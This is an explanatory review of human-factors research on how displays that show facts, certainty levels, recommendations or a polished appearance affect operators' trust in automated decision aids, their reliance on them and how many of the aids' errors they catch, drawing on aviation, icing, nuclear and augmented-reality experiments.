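# Whether facts, certainty levels, recommendations or a polished appearance change operators' trust in an AI system

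## Trust, reliance and reliability, and how experiments separate them

A decision aid gives a person information or advice about a choice and leaves the choice to that person. Some cockpit displays, diagnostic programs and chatbots are decision aids. Their designers must decide what to show the operator, the person who makes the decision or answers for it. For example, software that examines photographs of moles can help a doctor decide whether to take a biopsy. It could show only findings, such as an irregular border and two millimetres of growth since the last visit. It could show the same findings with a certainty of 80%. It could recommend a biopsy without showing the findings. Or it could give that same recommendation through a polished interface, with a pleasant voice and a human face.

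If the software behind all four screens is identical and makes the same mistakes, does the choice of screen still change how far the doctor trusts the system, how often the doctor follows it, and how many of its mistakes the doctor catches? Researchers have studied versions of this question since the 1990s, first with cockpit and targeting displays and lately with chatbots. Their results are easy to misread, because a display can raise trust without changing what people do, or lead people to follow the system more often while making them worse at spotting its errors.

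### Definitions

Reliability is how often the system's output is correct. An aid that gives the right advice in 75 of 100 cases is 75% reliable, regardless of what anyone thinks of it.

Trust is an attitude held by the operator. Most of this field borrows its definition from *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of research on trust between people and trust in machines. The review defines trust as the attitude that an agent, human or automated, will help someone achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Researchers usually measure trust by asking people to rate statements about the system.

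Reliance is the operator's behavior toward the system. With an aid that gives advice, researchers count how often people follow it. With automation that takes over a task, they look at whether the operator lets it run. *Measurement of Trust in Automation* (Kohn, de Visser and colleagues, 2021) describes reliance as not stepping in to correct the system or take over from it. Following wrong advice is over-reliance, and rejecting correct advice is under-reliance. Older papers on automation often call these misuse and disuse.

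Lee and See's main recommendation to designers was to "design for appropriate trust not greater trust". They consider trust appropriate when it matches what the system can do, which they call calibration, and when it rises and falls with differences in capability, which they call resolution. Someone who trusts an excellent system and a poor one about equally has low resolution, even if that level of trust suits one of them. Lee and See also noticed that trust often depends on surface features of an interface that have no obvious link to the system's capabilities. If so, a designer can raise trust without making the system more capable.

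### Holding reliability fixed

In ordinary use, presentation and reliability tend to change together. A new version of a product may both look better and work better, and either change could cause a later rise in use. Records of real use don't show which one did. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), a study of how people scrutinise chatbot answers, points out that conversation logs record what users say next but reveal little about their private beliefs and later decisions.

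To isolate the effect of presentation, researchers build one set of cases, decide in advance which pieces of advice will be wrong, and randomly assign people to different presentations of that same advice. Any difference between the groups beyond chance then comes from the presentation. Researchers can also vary reliability separately to see whether a display works differently with a good aid than with a mediocre one.

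In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2023) varied both the reliability of an automated aid and how much it explained its advice. Their 193 participants, mostly students, each completed 120 simulated missions, choosing between two uncrewed vehicles after the aid recommended one. The aid was 65% reliable for half the participants and 90% reliable for the rest. Within each half, some people saw the aid's scores for each vehicle, while others also saw how it had arrived at them, including which hazards it had taken into account. Researchers call this extra detail transparency. Testing two levels of reliability showed that its effect differed between them. With the 65% aid, the extra detail removed the additional under-reliance that low reliability otherwise produced. With the 90% aid, people were more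 prone to accept wrong advice, and the extra detail did not reduce this tendency.

The detail in that experiment was more than decoration, since a participant could see that the aid had left out a hazard. A certainty level can be informative in the same way. Imagine an aid that is right in 75 of 100 cases and labels half its advice "high certainty" and half "low certainty". Say 45 of the 50 high-certainty items are correct, and 30 of the 50 low-certainty ones. Now take an operator who, working alone, gets 70% of either group right. By following the advice labelled high and ignoring the rest, this operator makes 45 + 35 = 80 right decisions, five more than the aid manages by itself. The aid is still 75% reliable overall; the label has added information about single cases. (This works only if the labels match how often the advice is correct, the property known as calibration of stated confidence.)

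A human face or a smooth voice usually doesn't help people tell good advice from bad, because it looks and sounds the same when the advice is wrong. Outside the laboratory, polish might be weak evidence that a careful company made the product, but an experiment with fixed reliability deliberately removes that link. People in such an experiment who follow a certainty label may therefore be using it well, while those who follow advice because of a face are responding to something that cannot tell them whether the advice is right.

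A recommendation adds a step from finding to action, and that step can be wrong even when the finding is correct. To compare facts with recommendations fairly, an experiment should make the facts on one screen point to the same action as the recommendation on the other, even when the recommendation is wrong.

### Telling good advice from bad

The share of advice that operators follow is a poor measure of how well they choose what to follow. To measure that, researchers need both the hit rate, which is the share of correct advice that operators accept, and the correct rejection rate, which is the share of wrong advice that they reject. An operator who accepts all advice has a perfect hit rate but a correct rejection rate of zero.

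Signal detection theory, a method from the psychology of perception, turns these two numbers into two different ones. It assumes that each piece of advice strikes the operator as more or less sound, that correct advice strikes them as sounder on average, and that they accept whatever lies above some cut-off. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the average impression that correct advice makes and the average impression that wrong advice makes:

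d′ = z(hit rate) − z(rate of accepting wrong advice)

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. For example, z(0.50) is 0, z(0.80) is 0.84 and z(0.95) is 1.64. A d′ of zero means that the operator cannot tell correct advice from wrong advice. Response bias is where the operator places the cut-off, which reflects a general readiness to accept advice whether it is right or wrong. It is usually measured by c, which is minus one half of the sum of the same two z values. c is negative when the operator tends to accept advice and positive when the operator tends to reject it.

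In an invented example, an aid advises on 100 cases with two options each and is right in 75. With only two options, an operator who rejects wrong advice ends up with the right answer. Under presentation A, operators accept 80% of the correct advice and 40% of the wrong advice. Under presentation B, they accept 95% of the correct advice and 80% of the wrong advice.

| | Presentation A | Presentation B |
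|---|---|---|
| Correct advice accepted (of 75) | 60 | 71.25 |
| Wrong advice accepted (of 25) | 10 | 20 |
| Wrong advice rejected (of 25) | 15 | 5 |
| Right decisions (of 100) | 75 | 76.25 |
| Sensitivity, d′ | 1.09 | 0.80 |
| Response bias, c | −0.29 | −1.24 |

Display B scores higher on reliance, with operators following about 91 pieces of advice instead of 70, and slightly higher on right decisions, about 76 against 75. But operators using B also accept twice as much wrong advice, 20 cases instead of 10, and are worse at telling right advice from wrong. B leads to more right decisions only because most of the advice is good, so operators who agree more readily are right slightly more often.

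That advantage disappears if the aid's reliability drops below about 73% while the acceptance rates stay the same. At 60%, A produces 72 right decisions and B produces 65. The better display also depends on the stakes. Compared with A, B avoids about 11 wrongful rejections and adds 10 wrongful acceptances, so A is better once a wrongful acceptance is an eighth worse than a wrongful rejection. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a paper on testing how well people work with AI, accordingly defines over-reliance as a cut-off too lenient for the stakes and reflexive suspicion as one too strict.

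The example also shows why counting accepted errors can mislead. If all mistakes are equally serious and sensitivity stays at 0.80, more scepticism would not help operators under B, even though 20 of their roughly 24 wrong decisions come from accepting wrong advice. Their best cut-off is slightly more accepting than the one they use, but moving to it would gain them almost nothing. They could improve much only by getting better at telling good advice from bad. Operators under A, with their current sensitivity and a more accepting cut-off, could make about 79 right decisions, more than operators under B could make at any cut-off.

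Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, found contradictory evidence in published work about whether people follow AI too little or too much. In several studies, people with an AI did better than people alone but worse than the AI alone, which suggests that they followed it too little. But the same studies traced most of the lost performance to people accepting wrong advice, a sign of following it too much. Guo and colleagues therefore separate reliance loss, which comes from following the AI too often or too rarely overall, from discrimination loss, which comes from following it in the wrong cases. They measure both against an ideal decision-maker who sees the same information. They use only cases where the person and the AI disagree, because when the two agree, nobody can tell whose answer the person used.

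Real data suggest that people are often too reluctant to take an AI's advice. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) reanalysed ten datasets with more than 41,000 decisions on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfakes. The AI was right 77% of the time. When people's first answer conflicted with correct AI advice, they switched in only 34% of cases. When it conflicted with wrong advice, they kept their own correct answer in 80% of cases. These averages give a d′ of about 0.4 and a bias towards rejecting advice, which means that people favoured their first answer and were only weakly able to tell when to change it. In one dataset, on fake hotel reviews, the AI was 87% accurate and people alone were 51% accurate. Agreeing with the AI more often would have helped them a good deal, even if their judgment had not improved.

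So a display that makes people more compliant can help or harm, depending on how well the aid performs compared with the operator and how serious the consequences of errors are.

### Why ratings and behaviour diverge

Trust ratings are easy to collect, but they don't always show whether operators will rely on a system. In Lee and See's model, beliefs about a system shape trust, trust shapes the intention to use the system, and the intention leads to action only if circumstances allow. An operator may trust the automation but have no time to switch it on. Workload also matters, as does confidence in one's own skill. A person who trusts the aid but trusts themselves more may do the job by hand.

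A US Army study shows how wide the gap can get. *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025) tested 17 military aviators who averaged nearly 2,200 flight hours. In four trials of about five minutes, each aviator did four simulator tasks at once: tracking a target, managing resources, monitoring systems and handling communications. They could hand any task to automation, which was 70% reliable in two trials and 90% reliable in the other two. The aviators rated their general inclination to trust automation before the trials, and after each one they completed a 12-item checklist about the automation they had just used.

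The two ratings agreed with each other, but neither predicted how long the aviators left the automation running (all p values were above .48). Whether the automation was 70% or 90% reliable also had no detectable effect on use. Use did vary with the task and the workload. Aviators handed over resource management in 59 of 68 instances and tracking in 51, but communications in only 25 and monitoring in 24. They were also more likely to accept a prompt to switch automation on when their workload was high.

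With only seventeen people, though, a simple correlation has to reach about 0.48 to pass the usual test of significance, so the study could easily have missed a moderate link between trust and use. One such link appears in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), where people's rated willingness to rely on an AI correlated at 0.425 with how often they followed its recommendations. That correlation accounts for only about 18% of the variation between people. Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, reviewed the wider literature and found the average correlation across people to be "quite low".

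Reliance can also change over time while rated trust stays the same. Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024), in *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, gave 80 online participants an aid for judging whether an image was mostly blue or mostly orange. Over 300 trials, the aid's reliability rose from 50% to 100% for half of them and fell from 100% to 50% for the other half. Participants became more likely to switch to the aid's answer as its reliability rose and less likely as it fell, but rated trust stayed flat in both groups. Students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) relied heavily on AI although they thought it had low competence, citing invented facts and weak mathematics. They relied on it partly because it was socially easier to approach than a human expert.

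Trust ratings still have some value. According to *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a review of tests for skilled AI use, scores on both the 12-item trust scale and a newer three-item version change when researchers make a system more or less trustworthy, and scores on the shorter version predict people's *intention* to rely on the system. In Lee and See's model, intention comes one step before behaviour, and it doesn't show whether relying on the system would be wise.

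*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews how researchers measure the use of AI advice. Raees and Papangelis note that a person may report high trust in a system because it tends to agree with them, and that the rating does not measure whether they would notice a mistake. From 729 search results they kept 22 studies that measured objectively whether people relied on AI in the right cases, though the studies used different methods. Ten used what the review calls the traditional view, which scores only the final decision against the advice. Ten used a stricter view, which records the person's own answer first and then counts switches to correct advice and refusals of wrong advice. Under the traditional view, a person who already had the right answer and then sees an AI agree is scored as relying correctly, even though they did not rely on the AI.

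Holland and colleagues suspect that answering first, as the stricter method requires, may change how people see the advice that follows, and many real operators see the machine's answer before forming their own. The participants are also seldom the operators the results are supposed to describe. Twenty of the 22 studies used lay people or crowd workers, and about half of the 22 listed as a limitation that participants lacked relevant expertise or had little at stake.

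## Facts or instructions on the display (1990 to 2020)

A status display describes the situation, while a command display shows the operator which action to take. In *Status or Recommendation* (1990), Crocoll and Coury compared the two by having 32 people, in four groups, identify aircraft. When the aid was wrong, performance fell least in the group that saw only status information.

Groups of about eight people can't settle much, but the result suggested a reason to give operators facts instead of instructions. An operator who still has to choose the action has a chance to notice that the facts look odd. Over the next thirty years, most experiments also favored facts, at least for aids that make mistakes. Few of the researchers measured trust, so the experiments showed much less about it.

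### How a suggestion changes what people look at

Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, asked 30 airline pilots to reroute simulated flights around bad weather. The pilots had flown an average of 9,300 hours for airlines. Ten pilots used each of three versions of a planning program, all with the same weather data. In the sketching version, the pilot drew a route leg by leg and the computer worked out fuel and arrival time. The second version also let the pilot set limits on turbulence and rain, then ask for the shortest route within them. The third automatically proposed a route as soon as it detected a problem with the original plan.

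The researchers knew that the program wrongly treated weather forecasts as certain. For the third of four cases, they picked real weather that made it suggest a bad route between two severe thunderstorm cells that might merge. Four of the ten pilots who were automatically shown this suggestion chose the bad route, as did three of the ten who could ask for suggestions and one of the ten who sketched.

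Layton and colleagues emphasized the 40% figure, but the groups were small. A difference at least as large as four against one would occur by chance about three times in ten (Fisher's exact test). The first case gives stronger evidence that suggestions change choices. Of the 20 pilots with access to suggestions, 18 took the computer's route, while only two of the ten sketching pilots drew it. The computer's route was reasonable in that case, though most of the sketching pilots stayed further from the storm.

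The pilots thought aloud as they worked, which showed the researchers where this caution came from. One sketching pilot, choosing his next leg north of the storm, zoomed in on the map and saw that the direct leg passed close to the forecast storm. This made him wonder what would happen if the forecast was wrong. Pilots given a finished route usually looked at it on the national map, saw that it cleared the storm, checked the fuel and accepted it. They had the same data, but only the sketching version made pilots look closely at the part of the route near the storm. For this reason Layton and colleagues regarded "overreliant" and "overtrusting" as "rather shallow labels".

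The pilots in the third case did not simply accept the computer's route either. Nine of the ten who got the automatic suggestion also worked out a route on the other side of the storms, more than in either other group. Several of them then rejected that alternative only because it had moderate turbulence late in the route, and went back to the computer's route as the default without examining it as strictly. One said afterwards that he would have preferred the route he had rejected.

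Suggestions also prevented mistakes. In the second case, four sketching pilots went south into headwinds, using about 3% more fuel and taking eight minutes longer, while 19 of the 20 pilots with access to suggestions went north. Three of the sketching pilots had never opened the wind display. In the third case, one sketching pilot went all the way around the storms and burned 24% more fuel than necessary, and another came up with the bad route without a suggestion from the computer.

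### Automation bias

During the 1990s, the psychologists Linda Skitka and Kathleen Mosier studied what they called automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated aid instead of checking other evidence. It leads to omission errors, in which the operator misses a problem because the aid did not report it, and commission errors, in which the operator follows a wrong directive without checking it or despite evidence against it.

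*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, described an experiment with 80 students on a simplified flight simulator. The students tracked a moving target with a joystick while watching a map and gauges, and pressed a button whenever a gauge went into the red or the aircraft passed a waypoint. Half also had an automated monitor that announced these events and told them what to press. Skitka warned this half that the monitor could be wrong, but that the gauges and map were always right. Out of 100 events, the monitor failed to report six and gave the wrong instruction for another six.

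Students without the monitor responded correctly to 97% of the six events that it failed to report, compared with 65% for students with the monitor. Students with the monitor also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong directives, although the correct reading was on the same screen. Only one student followed none of them, and 23% followed all six. The monitor was still useful overall, because students who had it responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for those without it.

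Participants in this experiment saw facts and instructions on the same screen, so it did not compare a status display with a command display. Many followed the instructions even though they had been told that the facts were more reliable. Designers therefore can't assume that showing the evidence next to a recommendation will keep operators from following a bad one.

Reminders didn't help much either. In a second experiment, Skitka had 144 students do the same kind of task alone or in pairs. Adding the word "Verify" to every directive had no effect on errors, and neither did a second crew member. Telling students that they must verify directives had no reliable effect. Teaching them about the two kinds of error and how to avoid them cut commission errors from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, but didn't reduce omission errors.

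Mosier, Skitka and Heers reported in 1998 that experienced pilots of highly automated aircraft also made these errors in simulated flights. Making some pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable, regardless of whether they had been made so, were more likely to check the automation against other cues and made fewer errors. When explaining their decisions, pilots also tended to "remember" expected cues that had not been there. Operators' own accounts of what they checked may therefore be unreliable.

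People who follow a directive that the gauges contradict may not have looked at the gauges, or they may have looked and given the computer more weight. Skitka tried to separate these explanations by showing people the information from both sources in writing. Seventy students imagined piloting an aircraft after a loud bang. The computer told them to shut down engine 1, while the gauges showed that engine 2 was failing. Each student made 18 choices, with different stated reliabilities for the two sources. On a scale from −1 (always follow the gauges) to +1 (always follow the computer), the average was 0.01. When one source was more reliable, the great majority followed it. In a version about a car, 69 other students averaged −0.01.

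Skitka concluded that people in the simulator had mostly failed to look. The inference is indirect, since people reading a scenario have no joystick to handle and can hardly overlook a gauge that the text describes. But *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) reviews simulator experiments that support it. In those experiments, between 21% and 75% of participants acted on a wrong diagnosis from an aid. Most of them had not opened all the readings they needed to verify it, and only a minority of those who did open them made the error. In their own second experiment, Manzey and colleagues found signs that some people checked too little, some saw the contrary evidence but discounted it, and others looked at it without taking it in.

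### Pilots and ice

In 2001 Sarter and Schroeder compared facts with instructions more directly, in a study of ice on aircraft. Ice can build up on the wings or on the tailplane, the small horizontal surface at the back, and cause either to stall. Pilots recover from a wing stall by lowering the nose and adding power, but from a tailplane stall by pulling the nose up and retracting the flaps, so mistaking one for the other can make the situation worse.

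*Smart Icing Systems for Aircraft Icing Safety* (Bragg, Basar, Sarter and colleagues, 2002) describes the study. Twenty-seven commercial pilots each flew 20 landing approaches in a simulator that moved and shook as an iced aircraft would. Eight approaches involved wing ice, eight tailplane ice and four no ice. Nine pilots had no aid, nine had a status display that showed where the ice was, and nine had a command display that showed how to respond. The information was right 70% of the time.

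Pilots with either display handled icing better than pilots with no aid when the information was right, but worse when it was wrong. Wrong information hurt performance more with the command display, and more when the type of icing was unfamiliar. According to Manzey and colleagues' summary of the study, pilots mostly went wrong by following the aid even though the shaking they could feel contradicted it.

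Descriptions of the study differ on what the command group saw. Bragg and colleagues report that the command group saw the recommended response and the status group saw the location of the ice. Manzey and colleagues report that the command group saw both. If the command group never saw the location, its display added an instruction but also left out a fact, and the greater harm could come partly from the missing fact.

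Bragg and colleagues did not conclude that status displays are always better. They suggested that commands may be preferable when a pilot has to react immediately, as in a stall, even at the risk of some wrong actions. They favoured status displays where a wrong action would have very severe consequences, or where the pilot has more time. (McGuirl and Sarter later gave pilots a running indication of how sure the icing system was.)

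### Why a wrong instruction can do more harm

In the icing system, software infers from sensor signals that the ice is on the tailplane, and a rule then determines which response to instruct. A status display shows the inference and leaves the pilot to choose the response. To do that, the pilot has to think about tailplane ice, and may then recall that it usually makes the control column shake. If the whole airframe is shaking instead, something is wrong with the diagnosis.

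A command display is fast because it, in the words of Bragg and colleagues, "saves the crew the cognitive step" from diagnosis to action. But a pilot can follow the command without forming a view of where the ice is, and so may never compare such a view with the shaking.

A wrong instruction is also harder to trace to its cause than a wrong statement of fact. A pilot who sees the message "tailplane ice" can check that one claim against what the aircraft is doing. If the display wrongly shows "retract the flaps", the fault could be in a sensor, the inference or the rule, and the display doesn't show which. To check the instruction, the pilot has to work out which condition would justify it. More than one condition can justify the same action, so the pilot may still not find out what the system had assumed.

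Finally, an instruction gives operators a plan to return to if their own has problems. The flight planners who found turbulence on their own route went back to the one the computer had suggested, which a display of weather alone would not have given them.

How much the choice between commands and status messages matters depends on how often the aid is wrong. Suppose that a right command is worth one point more than a right status message, because the pilot reacts sooner, and that a wrong command costs three points more than a wrong status message. Commands then do better on average only if the aid is right more than 75% of the time. At 70% they score 0.2 points lower per case than status messages, and at 90% they score 0.6 points higher. The numbers are invented, but they show how one designer could be right to prefer commands and another to prefer status messages, if their aids differ in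 accuracy.

All of these steps can happen without operators trusting a command display more. Operators may have less reason to look at the evidence, and less evidence that bears directly on the command.

### Four stages of automation

The distinction between status and command is coarse, because "status" can mean anything from a raw reading to a finished diagnosis. In 2000 Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens proposed a finer scheme, which became the standard one. It divides the work that a machine can take over into four stages:

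1. acquiring information, for example sensing ice
2. analysing it, for example inferring that the ice is on the tailplane
3. choosing an action, for example recommending that the pilot retract the flaps
4. carrying the action out, for example retracting them automatically

The machine can do more or less of the work at each stage. At the third stage, it might list several options, recommend one, or choose one and carry it out unless the operator objects. Status displays belong to the first two stages and command displays to the third.

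Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007) used this scheme in a simulated military task. Eighteen participants decided how to engage targets, with four kinds of support compared at two levels of reliability. One kind organised information, and the other three helped with the decision to different degrees, up to recommending a single best choice. People decided faster when the advice was right, but wrong advice made their decisions less accurate than having no support, and accuracy fell most when the aid had recommended a single best choice.

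With the more reliable aid, wrong advice did more damage when it came through the three kinds of decision support than through information support. With the less reliable aid, it did damage through both. People may check a more reliable aid less, which would make them more likely to miss its rare mistakes. If so, the break-even sum above favors commands too much, since it assumes that the harm from each error stays the same as errors become rarer.

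An experiment by Manzey and colleagues complicates the case for status displays. In it, 56 engineering students supervised a simulated life-support system in a space capsule and repaired its faults. One aid diagnosed each fault. A second also listed the repair steps, and a third carried out those steps once the student agreed. Automation bias appeared with all three, regardless of how much the aid did. Only the third aid caused trouble when it stopped working and the students had to manage the faults by hand.

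All three of these aids displayed a diagnosis, and a wrong diagnosis could mislead a student before any instruction appeared. A dermatologist's screen that shows "melanoma" also counts as a status display, since it leaves the choice of treatment open. But a doctor can skip making their own diagnosis just as easily with that screen as with one that recommends a biopsy. Only a screen limited to findings, such as an irregular border, leaves the diagnosis to the doctor. The effect of showing "the facts" therefore depends largely on how far the machine has already interpreted them.

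More automation can make people check an aid's diagnoses more. Manzey and colleagues describe a 2002 experiment by Lorenz and others in which one aid recommended repairs and another carried them out unless the operator vetoed them. People with the second aid spent longer cross-checking its diagnoses. But the two groups worked under different time pressure, so the cause is unclear.

### Combining eighteen experiments

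Researchers call the pattern in much of this work the lumberjack effect, after the idea that taller trees fall harder. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues explain it as a trade-off. A higher degree of automation (DOA) improves performance and reduces workload while the automation works, but makes performance worse when it fails. Several of them had tested this in a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments. They counted one design as more automated than another if it covered later stages or did more within a stage.

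Few of the experiments had reported effect sizes, so the analysts used rankings. They ranked the designs in each experiment from least to most automated, then again by outcome, treating two designs as tied if they did not differ significantly. They used Kendall's tau to measure how well the two rankings agreed, from +1 for identical order to −1 for reversed order, and averaged tau across the experiments.

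| Outcome as automation increased | Experiments | Average tau | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +.509 | .0005 |
| Performance after a breakdown | 9 | −.337 | .031 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −.294 | .049 |
| Rated workload | 12 | −.242 | .056 |

Situation awareness is the operator's understanding of what is happening and what will happen next. The best-supported of these results is that automation helps in normal use. The harmful effects are smaller and closer to the threshold of statistical significance. The tau of −.337 describes how consistently the order of the designs reversed, not how much performance fell.

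The analysts then looked at six experiments comparing designs that analyse information with designs that choose an action. The trade-off looked much steeper in these experiments, with an average tau of +.68 for routine performance and −.90 for performance after a breakdown. They concluded that operators are much more vulnerable once a machine chooses actions for them, and that people should keep some part in those choices wherever a breakdown would be serious.

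The −.90 is less reliable than it looks because only two of the six experiments measured performance after a breakdown, and both came from Manzey's group in Berlin. The analysts also identified this boundary after the fact, while looking for reasons some experiments showed a stronger trade-off than others.

In the meta-analysis, "breakdown" covers only cases where the automation stopped working and people had to do the task by hand. Wrong advice is a different problem, because operators can see when an aid has stopped, but an aid giving wrong advice looks the same as usual. The analysts treated following wrong advice as a sign of poor situation awareness and grouped it with direct tests of what operators knew. They included only the accurate-advice results from Sarter and Schroeder's icing study, so the meta-analysis adds little to that study's finding that wrong commands do more harm than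 wrong facts.

### The dispute over real control rooms

Fourteen of the 18 experiments used students, and only three used people expert in the task. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) tested whether the lumberjack effect held for professionals. Licensed nuclear operators worked through realistic procedures in a full-scope simulator, which reproduces a power plant's control room. Their situation awareness rose as the degree of automation increased, the opposite of the prediction. The expected effects on workload and on performance during failures did not appear. Jamieson and Skraaning warned designers against applying results from simple tasks to complex work.

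Wickens and colleagues replied that the experiment had not tested their claim. The automation was a computerised system that guided crews through tests of the plant's pressure relief equipment. The "failure" was a valve that would not close, while the guidance system kept working. More help from a working aid might well make a faulty valve easier to deal with. A test of the lumberjack effect would have required the guidance system to stop or recommend a wrong step.

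Wickens and colleagues also objected to how the experiment measured situation awareness. It asked operators which plant readings were most important at a given moment, but an operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. Mica Endsley's method directly tests knowledge of the current state, which they thought was more likely to affect how operators respond to a failure.

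Wickens and colleagues also questioned the strength of the evidence. The experiment had eight crews in each condition and might have missed a real effect on failure performance. It had no measure of routine performance, which is half of the supposed trade-off. The operators' ratings of how far the automation left them out of the loop did fit the lumberjack effect, and Wickens and colleagues thought Jamieson and Skraaning had dismissed those ratings too quickly.

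The objection about the valve is the strongest. The guidance system never gave a wrong instruction, so the nuclear experiment cannot show whether professionals would have followed one. The complaint about situation awareness is weaker coming from this group, because their own meta-analysis had combined very different measures under that name. Wickens and colleagues called it an open question whether the effect holds in real control rooms. The icing study and the flight-planning study are still better evidence of how professionals handle bad advice, though they had only 27 and 30 pilots.

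### Little evidence about trust

Researchers in this period often explained their results in terms of trust, but few measured it. Layton and colleagues recorded routes and what pilots looked at. The icing results concern how well pilots flew, and the meta-analysis did not include trust as an outcome. Rovira and colleagues did collect trust ratings, but based their advice to designers on the accuracy of people's decisions. The preference for status displays is therefore based on what people did when an aid was wrong. That evidence doesn't show that people trust a command display more than an equally reliable status display.

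It also doesn't show that commands make people worse at telling good advice from bad. If commands made people more willing to agree but no worse at telling the two apart, the result would be roughly the trade-off that the lumberjack effect describes.

Skitka's first experiment comes closest to showing what people believed about an aid while they over-relied on it. Afterwards, students estimated that the monitor's directives had been right about 82% of the time; the true figure was 94%. They had still followed 65% of its wrong directives, so overestimating its accuracy can't explain their errors.

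Students who thought the monitor had given more wrong directives tended to follow fewer of them (r = −.44). Skitka's text describes the opposite pattern, in which the students who thought the monitor most reliable made the fewest errors, but the table of correlations doesn't support it. Since the students answered after the task, the correlation may partly reflect who had noticed the errors. Someone who catches a wrong directive has a reason both to ignore it and to rate the monitor lower.

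Commission errors correlated more strongly (.66) with agreement that the monitor let students "off-load responsibility" for the gauges and waypoints. With only 39 students, the difference between the two correlations could be due to chance. But it fits the task, because the joystick needed constant attention and a student could leave the gauges to the monitor even while considering it mediocre.

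## Realistic pictures, human-like machines and trust (2000 to 2024)

A designer can also leave the facts and instructions alone and change only how a machine looks, sounds or behaves towards its operator. Researchers have suggested several reasons why this might affect trust. People may assume that a detailed picture is accurate. They may treat machines as they treat other people, and like a polite one more. They may also infer from a voice and a face that a machine has a mind, and is therefore competent. Most experiments found small effects or none, and some of the larger effects came from designs that changed more than appearance.

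### Realistic pictures

Yeh and Wickens (2001), in *Display signaling in augmented reality*, had 16 military personnel pilot an unmanned aircraft and search for targets camouflaged in terrain shown at two levels of realism. For some targets, they also got a cue that was correct either 100% or 75% of the time.

Cues helped participants find the targets they expected but drew their attention away from unexpected ones. Both effects were weaker with less reliable cues. Greater realism made participants rely more on reliable cues.

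A cue that is always right cannot cause over-reliance, but an operator who looks only where the cue points can miss a second target that it did not mark.

Participants seem to have relied more on the cues without trusting the display more. Yeh and Wickens (2000), in *Effects of Cue Reliability, Realism, and Interactivity on Biases of Attention*, describe what appears to be the same experiment and report that realism did not directly influence trust in the display. Yeh's doctoral dissertation, *Attention and Trust Biases in the Design of Augmented Reality Displays* (2000), gives the same result and offers the explanation that targets were harder to see in the more detailed scenes.

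If so, participants may have relied on the cues because they were less able to find targets themselves. For example, a cue that an operator believes is right three times in four is of little use in a plain scene, where they would find 80% of targets unaided, but it is useful in a cluttered one, where they would find only 60%. The operator can trust the cue equally in both scenes and still follow it more in the cluttered one. With 16 participants, though, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect on trust.

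Smallman and St. John (2005), in *Naive Realism*, offer a different explanation for the appeal of realistic displays. They argue that people wrongly think of seeing as easy, accurate and complete, as though the eyes copied the world onto a screen inside the head. This belief leads to what they call "misplaced faith in realistic displays". Their remedies include simplified drawings and discreet warnings of likely error. The camouflage experiment does not test their account well, because the more realistic pictures also made the task harder. A proper test would compare more and less realistic pictures in which the targets were equally easy to find.

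Warden, Wickens and colleagues (2023), in *Fast, Accurate, But Sometimes Too-Compelling Support*, studied cues that a headset overlaid on the operator's view of a real room. Fifty-six students wore the headset and searched for one of 48 objects built from toy blocks. They studied a picture of the object for five seconds, then searched without help or with one of three cues: an arrow that pointed to the object as they turned their heads, a small overhead map of the room with the object's position marked, or an icon that kept the picture of the object in view.

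For half the students the cues were always right, and for the other half 17% of the cues were wrong. A wrong arrow or map indicated an object that looked similar to the target. The students who got wrong cues knew that this could happen, and could select a spare block to report that the target was absent.

The arrow helped students most when it was right, but they also followed it most uncritically when it was wrong. Their accuracy with the arrow fell from 89% when the cue was right to 13% when it was wrong, compared with a fall from 80% to 43% with the icon. Assuming that all errors came from accepting wrong cues or rejecting right ones, students' sensitivity to whether a cue was right was about 0.1 with the arrow and 0.7 with the icon. Students who followed a wrong arrow took about 11 seconds on average, while those who overrode it took about 41.

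Warden and colleagues suspect that the arrow was too compelling because it seemed to belong to the room. But the map was a flat drawing, and students followed a wrong map almost exactly as blindly as a wrong arrow. Both the arrow and the map gave a location, which students had to check against their memory of the picture. Students with the icon could compare the object with the picture directly. The experiment is therefore more a test of whether a cue leaves the operator something to check against than of realism.

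An earlier experiment that Warden and colleagues review gives better evidence for their suspicion. Soldiers got cues that were 85% reliable, either from an arrow in a headset or on a hand-held display. The arrow helped them more than the hand-held display when the cue was right, but did more harm when it marked something that was not a target.

### Polite and impolite automation

Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass argued in the 1990s that people respond to computers much as they respond to other people. In *Trust and Etiquette in High-Criticality Automated Systems*, Parasuraman and Miller (2004) asked whether this holds for machines that do serious technical work and have no face or voice.

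Parasuraman and Miller give the example of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which ran aground off Nantucket after the cable from its satellite antenna frayed. The autopilot switched to estimating the ship's position without correcting for wind and tide, and the display gave the crew no conspicuous sign of the change. Investigators wrote that the officers were "sailing the map display". Parasuraman and Miller interpret the lack of a clear warning as a breach of etiquette. A human navigator who had lost the signal would have spoken up, they argue, so the crew took silence to mean that all was well. But the crew could have made this mistake without thinking of the machine socially, because a display that looks nearly the same whether its data are good or bad can mislead anyone.

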